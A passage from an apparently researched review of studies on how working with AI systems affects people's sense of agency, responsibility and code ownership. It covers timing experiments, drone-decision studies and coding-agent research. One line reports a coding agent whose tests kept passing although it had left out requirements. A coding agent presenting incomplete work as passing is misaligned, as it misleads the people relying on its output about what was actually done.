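| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible had no detectable effect, perhaps because they already assumed they were. Telling them that they shared responsibility equally made their confidence a much worse guide to whether they were right, while the dynamic version improved both measures. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians in the equal group left part of the burden to the AI, but acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. Their closest measure was how much credit physicians gave themselves for the diagnosis. Physicians claimed less credit in both the equal group, which was the least accurate, and the dynamic group, which was the most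 accurate. Claiming less credit evidently did not stop the dynamic group from checking the diagnosis well.

*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) supports that possibility. It reports interviews with German trainee doctors in general practice about using language models. The trainees largely agreed that they could not transfer medical responsibility to a model, and that "The LLM said so" would not justify a decision. One trainee could imagine sharing responsibility if a manufacturer accepted legal liability. But the trainees also found the models' support a relief, and some worried that it might make them feel less responsible. Several thought this gap between perceived and actual responsibility could be misleading.

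Explanations may make people feel even less responsible. In an online experiment, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people classify prices with advice from an AI, given with or without an explanation of the features behind it. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent trusted its competence more and assigned it more responsibility. People who did either were more likely to replace a correct answer with the AI's wrong one, although transparency in itself was associated with fewer such mistakes. In Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting experiment, people who saw the possible consequences of a decision took more decisions back. Explaining how an agent reached its answer may make the answer seem more like the agent's own, while explaining who could be harmed may remind people of what is at stake. Nobody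 has yet compared the two kinds of explanation in an experiment that also measures how responsible people feel.

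## Experiments that measure the sense of agency

Asking people directly about their sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an event themselves, has drawbacks. The question "Did you do that?" can seem bizarre when nobody else could have done it, according to *Sense of Agency* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt the same in all of them.

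Experiments on intentional binding avoid such questions by having people estimate a time interval instead.

### A key press and a tone

Suppose a participant presses a key whenever she likes, a tone sounds 500 milliseconds later, and she estimates the interval at 430 milliseconds. On other trials, she relaxes her hand and the experimenter pushes her finger down on the key. The interval is the same, but she now estimates it at 510 milliseconds. The 80-millisecond difference is the binding. These numbers are invented, but *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* used a similar trial in virtual reality. Pressing a button switched on a lightbulb after 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds, and participants estimated the interval and rated how much they themselves had caused the light to turn on.

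In the original method, which takes longer, participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. In some blocks they press without causing a tone, or hear a tone they didn't cause, which shows how they time each event alone. When the press causes the tone, they tend to place the press later and the tone earlier than in those blocks. If the press shifts by 15 milliseconds and the tone by 45, a real interval of 250 milliseconds would seem to last 190.

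According to Wen and colleagues, the most important feature of binding is that it disappears when the action is involuntary. Researchers therefore interpret stronger binding as a stronger sense of agency. A participant who wants to seem responsible is unlikely to know which estimate would help her. But single estimates vary so much that researchers have to average many trials, so they can use binding to compare two ways of working with an agent, but not to find out how much agency a nurse felt in one patient's case.

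### How much automation

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied the measure to a simulated autopilot. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, watched an aircraft follow its route. Avoiding another aircraft on the path meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. The autopilot took over one more of these steps at each higher level of automation. A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the heading was engaged, showing whether the conflict was resolved, and the participant estimated the delay.

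| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Third | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

With each step up in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer, which means that binding weakened. They also gave lower ratings of how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, on a scale from 0 to 3. The correlation between each participant's time estimates and ratings averaged −0.84. But each correlation was calculated from only four pairs of values, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly, even if they measure different things.

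Full automation is hard to compare with the other levels because participants pressed nothing and estimated the delay from a green light and a sound instead of from their own action. The first three levels are more informative because participants pressed the same button and waited for the same message. They judged the delay to be longer when the autopilot had done more of the work before the press. The third level resembles the position of a nurse who approves assignments one at a time. Nothing happens until she presses the button, yet she may have a weaker sense of causing the result than if she had made the decision herself.

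The experiment had no matching trials in which participants played no part, so Berberian and colleagues compared the raw time estimates. People who have just worked out a heading may judge time differently from people who have been waiting for something to do, even if their sense of agency is the same. The level of automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that varies with the task.

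Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found that some help from a machine strengthened the sense of agency. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. At each level of automation, a computer removed a fixed percentage of their error. If a participant's hand would have put the cursor 60 pixels off centre, the screen showed it 40 pixels off at 33% automation and 3 pixels off at 95%. At full automation the cursor stayed on the centre whatever the participant did. The researchers did not tell the participants about the help.

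After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had over the cursor and how well they had done. They felt more in control at 33% automation than with no automation, and about the same at 66% as at 33%. Their ratings of control at 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ significantly from those with no automation. They felt less in control than with no automation only at 95% and above. They rated their own performance highest with full automation.

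Good performance may explain why help at first increased the sense of control. People judge their control partly by whether they get the result they wanted and partly by whether it matches what they expected from their movements. At 33% automation, the cursor stays closer to the target than usual, and a participant can easily put this down to her own skill. At 95%, the cursor hardly leaves the target even when her hand drifts, so she notices that something else is moving it. When the computer instead increased the error by 66%, participants felt less in control, as this explanation predicts.

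Differences between the tasks may also explain why the two experiments gave different results. In the tracking task, participants steered throughout and the help visibly improved their results. In the aircraft task, the autopilot took over whole steps, and Berberian and colleagues report no performance improvement that participants could have credited to themselves. Participants in the aircraft task also knew what the autopilot was doing, as a supervisor normally would. That knowledge may matter less than it seems, since Ueda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which help increased people's sense of agency even though they knew they were being helped.

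The experiment shows that people can feel as much in control when a computer corrects 90% of their tracking error as when it corrects none. A supervisor's feeling of control may therefore be a poor guide to how much control she has. The 90% figure is a percentage of tracking error, so it doesn't mean that a nurse can leave nine assignments in ten to an agent and still feel in control. Ueda and colleagues expect the turning point to vary with the task. They also measured only ratings, so nobody knows whether binding would have followed the same curve.

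### Giving orders and carrying them out

A nurse who sets an agent's rules is in some ways like a person who gives orders. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) asked whether agency and responsibility pass from the person who receives an order to the person who gives it. Volunteers took turns as the commander, the person who acted and the victim. In some trials the commander ordered the second person to give the victim painful electric shocks, and in others people chose freely.

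Binding was weaker in people who acted under orders than in people who chose freely, which fits Milgram's view of obedience. But it was also weaker in commanders when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. By this measure, commanders did not gain the agency that the people obeying them lost.

Like a commander, the nurse who writes the rules decides what should happen and leaves the act to something else. But a commander orders a particular act against a particular victim, while her rules cover patients she has never seen, which could make her feel more detached. On the other hand, she may find it harder to see the outcome as somebody else's doing, because the triage agent, unlike a commander's subordinate, can't refuse or share the blame. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

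The measure is also less informative for commanders, because they made no movement when someone else delivered the shock. Participants who watched the fully automated aircraft were in a similar position. Weak binding may show only the unsurprising fact that people don't experience another person's key press as their own.

Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, draw a much stronger conclusion from this experiment, arguing that ordering someone to do something reduces the sense of agency and so inevitably reduces the sense of responsibility. Time estimates can't establish that the sense of responsibility falls too. An officer may have no sense of having pulled the trigger and still believe she is responsible for the death because she gave the order.

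Pagliari and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people had one action, a medium number or a larger number to choose from, and their sense of agency grew with the number of actions. By contrast, people who oversaw drones felt less responsible only when they had a single option. The sense of agency may increase gradually with freedom of choice, while felt responsibility may depend on having any choice at all. But the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a possibility.

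### Working with an unreliable assistant

If binding measures how strongly people feel that a result is their own doing, it should be weakest when a machine makes the choice. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) reports results that are hard to reconcile with this. Participants saw a cloud of moving dots and had to avoid it by pressing the left or right arrow key. They chose the key themselves in half the trials and had to press the one selected by an assistance system in the other half. A sound followed 0.25 to 1.25 seconds later, and they estimated the delay. The analysis covers 34 people, who each did 432 trials.

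One version of the system was less accurate than the participants, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate. Participants underestimated the delay by an average of 159 milliseconds with the least accurate version, 146 with the middle one and 127 with the most accurate. So binding was strongest with the least accurate version, which participants also found the least useful. The difference appeared only when the system displayed a confidence level for its choice.

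Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that people put more effort into a task when they can't rely on their assistant, and that binding reflects this effort. A nurse might feel more involved when working with an agent that often makes mistakes, because she has to watch it closely, than with a very good one, which might let her stop paying attention.

The effect of who made the choice is less clear. When the system gave no confidence level, participants underestimated the delay by 156 milliseconds if the system had chosen the key and by 121 milliseconds if they had chosen it themselves. Binding was therefore stronger when people carried out the machine's choice, the reverse of what Caspar and colleagues found with human orders. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people who aren't given a confidence level rely on other cues, such as the level of automation. That doesn't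 explain why carrying out the machine's choice would strengthen the sense of agency.

The researchers deliberately did not ask participants how much control they felt, because the answers might have influenced later ratings of the system. It is therefore unclear whether participants felt more in control with the bad assistant or only worked harder. Effort also makes binding harder to interpret in other experiments. If researchers take weaker binding to mean less agency when automation increases, and stronger binding to mean more effort when a system is unreliable, they can explain almost any result after the fact.

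### Cadets who decide whether to fire

Ratings and binding changed together in the aircraft task, but not in two experiments with military cadets. The first, a pilot study reported in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), had 31 cadets at the Belgian Royal Military Academy play drone operators. A radar display showed groups of allies and sometimes one enemy. If a cadet did not attack the enemy, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill nearby allies.

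In the difficult cases, the cadets had to weigh these risks. If 20 allies each had a 40% chance of being killed, the attack would kill eight of them on average, so holding fire would be better. With ten allies and a 30% chance, it would kill three on average, so attacking would be better. The cadets did one block of trials with only a basic visual aid, one with a scale that showed the risk to allies, and one in which the system recommended whether to attack. After each block, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

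The average rating was 84 with the basic aid, and significantly lower with the risk scale (72) and the recommendation (59). Yet the cadets' decisions hardly changed. They did not attack significantly more or less often with support, and they chose the option with the lower expected losses in 94%, 93% and 96% of trials. However, each cadet gave only three ratings, and the blocks plainly differed in how much help the system gave. Some cadets may have lowered their ratings because a lower rating seemed the logical answer, as Wen and colleagues warn.

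Support had no significant effect on binding, which Salatino and colleagues measured with a tone shortly after each decision. But binding was weaker in the morally difficult trials than in the easy ones, at 119 milliseconds compared with about 146. They suggest that cadets may have disengaged from decisions that could kill their allies, which would fit Bandura's theory. They also acknowledge that their program may not have spread the three possible delays evenly between difficult and easy trials. They calculated binding by subtracting each estimate of the delay from 500 milliseconds, the average delay, so binding would have seemed weaker in the difficult trials if those happened to include more of the longest delays.

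In the later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets again played drone operators, but with an aggressive AI, a conservative AI or no AI. Binding was stronger in the morally difficult situations, the opposite of the pilot result. Cadets rated their responsibility lower when they worked with either AI.

The increase in binding and the fall in responsibility come from different comparisons. Binding, the measure of agency, was stronger in hard situations than in easy ones, while cadets felt less responsible when they worked with an AI than when they worked without one. A cadet could be more absorbed in the hard decisions than in the easy ones and still feel less responsible for all of them when an AI was involved. The results therefore don't show that AI support changed agency and responsibility in opposite directions.

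### A partner called Bobby

Another pair of experiments compared the two measures directly. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), participants pressed the space bar to stop a growing circle. The later they pressed, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the maximum. They did this alone or with Bobby, a smiling avatar that the researchers introduced as an artificial partner. Bobby was a program that acted in 30% of trials, and only once the circle was large.

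When someone stopped the circle, a tone sounded, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants reproduced the interval by holding down the space bar, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The second experiment added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. The analysis covers 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second, and includes only trials ended by the participant, not by Bobby. An interval score below 1 means that people reproduced an interval shorter than the actual one.

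| Condition | Control, first experiment | Control, second experiment | Interval, first experiment | Interval, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 72 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby only watches | Not tested | 70 | Not tested | 0.87 |
| Bobby can act | 63 | 62 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control when Bobby could act, even in trials where they had stopped the circle themselves. Yet they also reproduced the interval as shorter, which would normally indicate a stronger sense of agency. The averages in the first experiment correspond to reproducing an 800-millisecond interval as about 784 milliseconds when alone and 728 with Bobby. People who watched the circle stop by itself reproduced the interval as longer than it was, with a score of 1.10, and rated their control at 32.

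The evidence that rated control fell is much stronger than the evidence that binding increased. Le and colleagues calculated how much more likely the data from both experiments together were if there was a real difference than if there was none. The data were more than a thousand times as likely for rated control, but only three times as likely for binding. In the second experiment, binding when Bobby only watched did not differ significantly from binding in either of the other conditions, which gives only weak support to the claim that binding grows only if the partner can act.

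Le and colleagues explain the lower ratings partly by diffusion of responsibility. People who think about what a partner might do find it harder to decide whether to act, and then feel less in control. They offer two explanations for the stronger binding. One is that pressing the key is more of a choice with Bobby, because the participant can leave it to him, whereas a participant alone has to press it to avoid the worst result. The other is that people may need to keep track of which actions are theirs when someone else could have done the same thing.

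Le and colleagues did not compare Bobby with a human partner, as they acknowledged in an interview for *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026). However, in experiments reported in the doctoral thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, people rated their control lower with any partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictators likewise felt about as responsible with a computer partner as with a human one.

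Binding seems to depend more on the partner. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people shared a task with another human or with a machine, either a humanoid robot or a simple motor. Their sense of agency, measured by time estimates, declined sharply with the motor. The robot, Bobby, had a face, a name and supposed feelings, which the motor lacked. But the tasks also differed, so appearance may not be the reason.

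People can also differ in felt responsibility without differing in binding. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* describes an early experiment in which two people took turns making finger movements that set off tones, one leading and the other following. Leaders and followers showed similar binding, but followers reported feeling less responsible for the tones.

### Agency or only causation

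One reason for these disagreements may be that binding doesn't measure agency. Marc Buehner argued in 2012 that binding comes from causation, not intentional action. If people know that one event causes another, they may expect the two to be close together in time and judge the interval as shorter, whoever or whatever caused the first event. As evidence, Le and colleagues cite experiments that found binding in causal chains with no intentional action. They also cite one that found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements, which contradicts the finding that first made binding seem to measure agency. A later study, however, contradicts this second result.

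Defenders of the measure accept that causation affects binding but argue that intention has an additional effect. They recommend comparing a voluntary action with an event that has the same causal relation to the effect but that the participant didn't intend. Any difference in binding between the two should come from the intention. By this standard, comparing a key press that causes a tone with a tone that has no cause is a poor test, because both causation and intention differ.

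Some of the experiments on automation meet the standard better than others. In the first three levels of the aircraft task, the same button engaged the same kind of command, so causation alone can't easily explain why binding changed. In the virtual partner experiments, too, the participant's press stopped the circle and was followed by the same events whether or not Bobby could act. The results for full automation and for commanders are harder to defend, since participants judged the effect of something they hadn't done. Even where causation can be ruled out, agency isn't the only possible explanation, because differences in effort and attention could also affect how people judge time.

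Le and colleagues adopt a compromise in which the two measures capture different things. Binding measures an unreflective feeling of having caused something, and ratings measure a considered judgment that takes account of the situation, including who else could have acted. This would explain why the two agree in some experiments and not in others. But the compromise is hard to test, because neither agreement nor disagreement counts against it. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which changes in a task should affect the feeling, the judgment or both.

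### From agency to felt responsibility

Even the ratings in these experiments seldom concern responsibility. Berberian and colleagues asked people how strongly they had caused a manoeuvre, Ueda and colleagues about control over a cursor, and Le and colleagues about control over an outcome. Le and colleagues nevertheless interpret their ratings as a conscious attribution of responsibility, and Dolan writes that people who work with a virtual agent feel less responsible, although the participants said only that they felt less in control.

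The cadet experiments are the exception and provide the most useful evidence here. They suggest that advice alone can make people feel less responsible, even when they make every decision themselves and decide much as they would have without it. The health professionals in van der Waa and colleagues' study gave their highest responsibility ratings when the agent only advised them, but the published ratings don't cover the round in which they worked alone. They might have felt even more responsible in that round.

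Binding can't measure the sense of agency in people who only watch, because they must act themselves and the effect must follow within seconds. Even when people do act, researchers usually measure binding with an effect that has little moral weight. Salatino and colleagues' cadets estimated the delay before a neutral tone and never learned how many people their decisions had killed. Days passed between the nurse's rules and the man's death, so no method based on short intervals can measure how she experiences the connection between them.

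Researchers could build an agent that shows the effects of each rule as soon as a nurse chooses it. They could measure intentional binding between her choice and the display, then check whether nurses who saw the display felt more responsible than nurses who did not when the agent later applied the rule. This would help test whether delay explains why van der Waa and colleagues' participants felt detached.

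## Studies of programmers who use coding agents

Laboratory measures of the sense of agency cover a few seconds, but programmers may have to deal with a coding agent's work for years. They tell the agent what they want, and it plans the change, edits the files and runs the tests. They can then read the code line by line, test whether the program works, or accept the result without looking at it.

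The health professionals had no such choice in the autonomous triage design, because the agent moved on too quickly for them to keep up. If people who read and understand an agent's work feel as responsible for it as for their own work, designers could give supervisors time to read the agent's work instead of asking them to make decisions.

### How much of the work people still do

In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students at a Latin American university who had a week, ending on 6 October 2026, to build an application with coding agents. Agents made 76% of the 1,051 commits (saved sets of changes). The true share may be higher, because students did not always declare an agent's work. The instructions that students recorded had a median length of 15 words, and 13% had three words or fewer, such as "continue". The median student spent eight hours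 on the assignment and read 30% of the generated code before committing it.

The course required students to use agents, so these figures don't show how professionals divide the work. Data from open-source projects are broader but older. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined changes that five coding agents had submitted to popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Agents had written every commit in 54% of the changes that projects accepted, excluding those from OpenAI's Codex, which does not sign its commits. In the rest, a person or an automated tool had added at least one commit. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so people probably write less of the code now.

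### Less ownership, the same accountability

Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026), in *Whose Code Is It?*, varied how much an AI coding assistant did and asked developers how they felt about the code. The assistant gave minimal help at low autonomy, made substantial suggestions at medium autonomy, and generated the complete code at high autonomy. Every participant worked in all three conditions. The study had 30 participants, according to Camargo's (2026) research note *It Is Not My Code Anymore*.

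The more the assistant did, the less the participants felt that the code was theirs. They identified with the code about as much at medium autonomy as at low, but much less at high autonomy, where the assistant wrote all of it. They felt less responsible at medium and high autonomy than at low, although they felt somewhat responsible in every condition. They tended to attribute ownership and responsibility to themselves at low autonomy and to the AI at high autonomy, and were undecided at medium.

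What they were willing to tell other people changed much less. They became less comfortable claiming ownership in front of technical reviewers, but they were equally willing in every condition to describe how they had made the code and to accept accountability for production systems (software in actual use).

A programmer can accept accountability for code without feeling psychological ownership of it, because the two have different grounds. She may feel that code is hers because she put effort and ideas into it and knows it well, which is less true when an assistant writes it. She answers for a working system because that is her job, whoever wrote the code. Programmers were used to this long before AI. Camargo points out that they say "my code" about code they inherited or are only expected to repair, and that maintaining it doesn't make them its authors.

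Programmers who use coding agents also decide whether to release the code. In Camargo's invented example, an AI model writes an expression that divides one by zero, a developer approves the change without paying close attention, and the program fails just as a student is trying to enrol. The developer did not write the expression, and reading it more carefully would not have made her its author. She can still accept that she has to answer for releasing it. Similarly, the health professionals in the first triage study felt responsible for the patients but not for the agent's assignments.

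Developers may also accept accountability in an experiment because doing so has no consequences and they know what a professional is supposed to answer. Camargo notes that the programming studies do not show how people attribute code after a failure, which is when Bandura would expect them to be most tempted to disown it. With only 30 participants, Seo and colleagues could also have missed a small drop in willingness.

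Like the cadets, some participants may have given lower ownership ratings because that seemed the logical answer. But they could have reasoned the same way about accountability and evidently did not, so the difference between the two ratings is more convincing than the size of either one.

### When agents also write the specification

Pinto and colleagues' students were supposed to stay in control through spec-driven development. In this method, the developer first writes a specification of what the program must do, with checkable criteria, and the agent then writes code to meet it. The specification is the closest thing in programming to the nurse's rules.

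In practice, agents also committed 69% of the 277 specifications. Students marked only three as handwritten and did not declare who had written the rest. One request for a specification read, in full, "you can write the spec". Students revised only 12% of the specifications after work on the code had begun. The study therefore can't show how people feel about code that follows a specification they wrote themselves.

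Of the 36 students, 33 answered a survey after presenting their applications. Only 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, and 33% agreed that the specification was. They credited themselves with a median of 50% of the ideas but 20% of the code. One explained, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer".

Of the students, 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague, 61% that they knew where each feature was, and 55% that they could modify the code without the agent. Yet 17 students (52%) felt responsible for its defects. Only nine felt that the code was truly theirs, so at least eight felt responsible for defects in code they did not fully regard as their own. Six of the 17 did not think they could modify the code without the agent.

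These six students show that people can feel responsible for work they did not write and do not understand well enough to change. The students could still have asked the agent to repair the work, so they may not have felt powerless. Their instructor was one of the researchers, so they may also have given the answer they thought he wanted, although the survey did not count towards their grades.

Students who had read more of the generated code tended to feel more strongly that it was theirs (correlation 0.43) and to know it better (0.35). The share of a team's commits that agents had made was not significantly related to how much ownership its members felt.

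This is the most direct evidence that reading can partly replace writing, but it has weaknesses. With 33 people, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7. The researchers also calculated 36 correlations without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about two significant results among 36, and they found 16, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But the correlation between reading and ownership would not be significant after a strict correction.

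The correlation also doesn't show that reading the code made students feel more ownership. Students who already felt that the project was theirs may have made more effort to read it. Confident programmers may have found the code easier to read and also felt more entitled to call it theirs, and confidence in programming correlated more strongly with ownership (0.57) than reading did. A teacher could separate these possibilities by requiring randomly chosen teams to read all their code before committing it. The reported correlations also concern ownership and knowledge, so they don't show whether students who read more felt more responsible for defects.

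Directing an agent may make people feel that the code is theirs even if they haven't read it. One student had read none of the code and credited the agent with writing all of it, yet felt that it was theirs because they had the ideas, chose the technologies and tried to guide the AI. In 14 pairs, both members answered the survey and one had made more commits than the other. The member with more commits felt more ownership in ten of these pairs, but did not know the code significantly better. Differences between projects can't explain the difference in ownership, because both members of a pair worked on the same project. But with only 14 pairs, the difference is barely significant (p = 0.046).

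The students' estimates of their own contribution were not very accurate either. Eleven of them had never marked a commit as handwritten or hand-edited, yet they credited themselves with a median of 20% of the code. They may have counted ideas and instructions as writing, or forgotten to declare their edits. In either case, a student's estimate of her share shows how she feels about the code but is a poor measure of her causal responsibility for it.

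### With and without ChatGPT

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 59 undergraduates half an hour to complete three short programs. They randomly assigned the students to use either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features turned off. Random assignment makes it less likely that differences between the groups arose because some students were keener or more confident than others. The analysis covers 29 students with ChatGPT and 26 without.

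| Measure | With ChatGPT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 44.6% | 80.8% |
| Psychological ownership, from 1 to 5 | 2.92 | 4.30 |
| Students who claimed sole authorship | 7% | 50% |
| Students who accurately recalled a line of their code | 48% | 85% |
| Score on questions about the tasks, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
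| The same questions two days later | 39% | 52% |

The experiment assigned access to ChatGPT at random, so it gives good evidence that access made these students feel less ownership. It doesn't show whether coding agents would have the same effect, because the students had to copy code out of a chat window themselves. The researchers did not measure felt responsibility, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about it.

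The average of 44.6% may combine two different groups. Fifteen of the 29 students pasted the instructions or the starting code into ChatGPT and accepted its solution. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues do not report ownership separately for each group. If the 14 who wrote their own code claimed as large a share of it as the students without ChatGPT did, the 15 who pasted would have claimed only about 11% on average. How people use a tool could therefore affect their sense of ownership more than whether they have it. But the students chose how to use ChatGPT, so even separate figures would not show that pasting reduced their sense of ownership.

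Students with ChatGPT also spent less time on the tasks, 16 minutes on average compared with 24. They may have remembered less because they thought less about the code or because they saw it for a shorter time. If the shorter time was the reason, programmers could make up for much of the loss by using the saved minutes to read the code.

### Reading instead of writing

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, came closer to testing this. They had 69 people do one programming task with AI and a different one without. Most were students, but 14 were professional developers and eight were researchers. Participants had up to 75 minutes for each task, then up to 20 minutes to answer questions that another AI model had generated about the code they had just submitted. They could look at the code while they answered, but could not use AI.

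Participants completed more of the task with AI, scoring a median of 84 points out of 100, compared with 35 without it. But they answered a median of 87.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% when they had written the code without AI. After allowing for differences between tasks and people, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1 to 11.

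The loss is small, considering how much more of the task participants completed. People seem able to explain most of a short program written by AI if they can look at the code. Bergh and colleagues' students did worse, but they had to answer from memory, and programmers may be able to explain a line they see even if they can't recite it. The loss was severe on the task where AI helped most, which was writing a set of software tests. Master's students who used AI for it answered an average of 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 93% for those who wrote the tests themselves. Only about a dozen students did this task, so the exact figures are unreliable, but people may understand an assistant's work least on the tasks where it helps most.

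Martin-Lopez and colleagues describe their result as a loss of "code ownership", meaning the ability to answer questions about the code. They did not ask whether participants felt that the code was theirs. This matters because students who directed the agent more seemed to feel more ownership without knowing more. Feeling that a program is one's own may require a different kind of involvement from being able to explain it.

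Professionals also disagree about which kind of participation matters. *Vibe coding* means building software mainly by describing what you want and letting an AI write the code. The participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) saw responsibility as a human duty and attributed ownership of the product to whoever had defined the intent and guided the process, even if that person had not written the code.

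Developers at the bank BNY Mellon put more weight on writing code themselves. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 people there about how AI assistants affected their productivity. Several brought up the authorship of code and their accountability for it, and three made the point that there is "nothing like doing it yourself". Their reasons were partly practical. When software fails in use, someone has to find the fault quickly, and one developer said that "if you wrote the majority of it, you'd know exactly where the issue is". A manager worried that new team members simply accept code if it works.

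Writing code may matter because programmers come to know the code, or because they value what they have made. Careful reading could in principle give them the same knowledge, but not the sense of having made the code. The interviews suggest that both reasons apply, but they come from a single company, where developers used GitHub Copilot and not the more autonomous agents that came later.

Reading an agent's code can replace writing it only if programmers do read it, and they have less reason to when the code appears to work. In *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Transfer in AI Pair Programming*, developers tended to accept Copilot's suggestions with less scrutiny than they gave a human partner's. Some of the students Pinto and colleagues studied tested only the interface or relied on automated tests. One student reported that the tests kept passing even though the agent had left out some requirements.

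Experienced developers may manage better than students. Pinto and colleagues cite research in which professionals kept control of agents by delegating in detail. To write a detailed instruction, a developer has to make many of the decisions herself, so she knows what to look for when the code comes back. A student who typed "continue" has to reconstruct decisions that the agent made alone. The triage nurse might likewise learn more from an agent's assignments if she had written detailed rules first.

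### Who repairs an agent's work

How developers respond when an agent's code fails could show whether they still treat it as their own. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, before coding agents, developers fixed roughly half of their own defects, and the main reason they gave was a sense of responsibility for their own code. If developers no longer feel that an agent's code is theirs, they might leave its defects for someone else to fix.

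Developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which others can review before merging them into the project. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for pull requests that corrected an agent's accepted pull request within 30 days, and used human annotators and an AI model to check that each was a fix.

About 4.5% of the agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix. Over a shared period, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of people's needed one, and within the same projects the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. For agents' changes, the agent that made the original change submitted 69.6% of the fixes, people submitted 27.4%, and a different agent submitted the rest. People submitted 89% of the fixes to human changes.

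The figures record who submitted a fix, but not who noticed the fault or asked for the repair, so they can't show whether people left the agents to correct their own mistakes. A developer who gets a complaint, traces the cause and tells the agent to correct it has taken responsibility for the defect, but the fix is recorded as the agent's. It would be recorded the same way if the agent had found and corrected the fault without the developer's knowledge.

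People appear far more active in another study that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite. Sawada and colleagues followed 508 agent-generated files and found that people made 83.2% of all commits to them. The two results are compatible, because a file can change for many reasons besides a fault in a recent pull request. An agent could submit most of the quick fixes while people did most of the other work on the same files.

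The records of code review are also hard to interpret. In a further study they cite, 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, but some developers may have read the code on their own computers without leaving a comment. Within the same project, pull requests with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Reviewers probably commented more on difficult changes, which were also more likely to fail, so the data don't show whether review prevents later faults.

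### Responsibility in the terms of service

Companies that provide coding tools are much clearer about who is responsible. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 contracts and policy documents for nine tools, as they stood in February 2026. Providers typically give users any rights the provider has in the generated code and make users responsible for checking and using it.

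Under OpenAI's terms, users "own the Output" but must evaluate whether it is accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate. GitHub makes users responsible for ensuring that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Anthropic's consumer terms put use of the service "solely at your own risk" and limit the company's total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Cursor, JetBrains and Replit require users to compensate them for certain claims or losses from use of their tools.

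These contracts give users ownership of the kind of code that Seo and colleagues' participants felt was no longer theirs. Legal ownership doesn't depend on effort or knowledge, so a contract can give a developer full rights to a program she has never read. The contracts fit better with the participants' steady willingness to accept accountability. But accepting accountability for a system at work doesn't mean agreeing that the tool's maker should bear none.

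An older survey suggests that many users would reject that division. In *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant on Developer Productivity and Experience in the Enterprise* (2024), 89.2% of respondents felt responsible for keeping copyrighted material out of their code, and 96.2% thought the assistant was responsible. So most must have held both themselves and the assistant responsible, though they may have meant the company behind it when they said the assistant was responsible.

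Treude argues that the contracts suit a person who closely supervises an assistant better than one who delegates a long series of changes to an agent. The terms treat delegation as ordinary use. Anthropic's terms, for instance, cover actions such as "software manipulation", so a user bears the risk of what the agent does as well as what it writes. Under such terms, someone who reads every line before release is as responsible as someone who accepts the code unread, although the first person had a much better chance to prevent harm.

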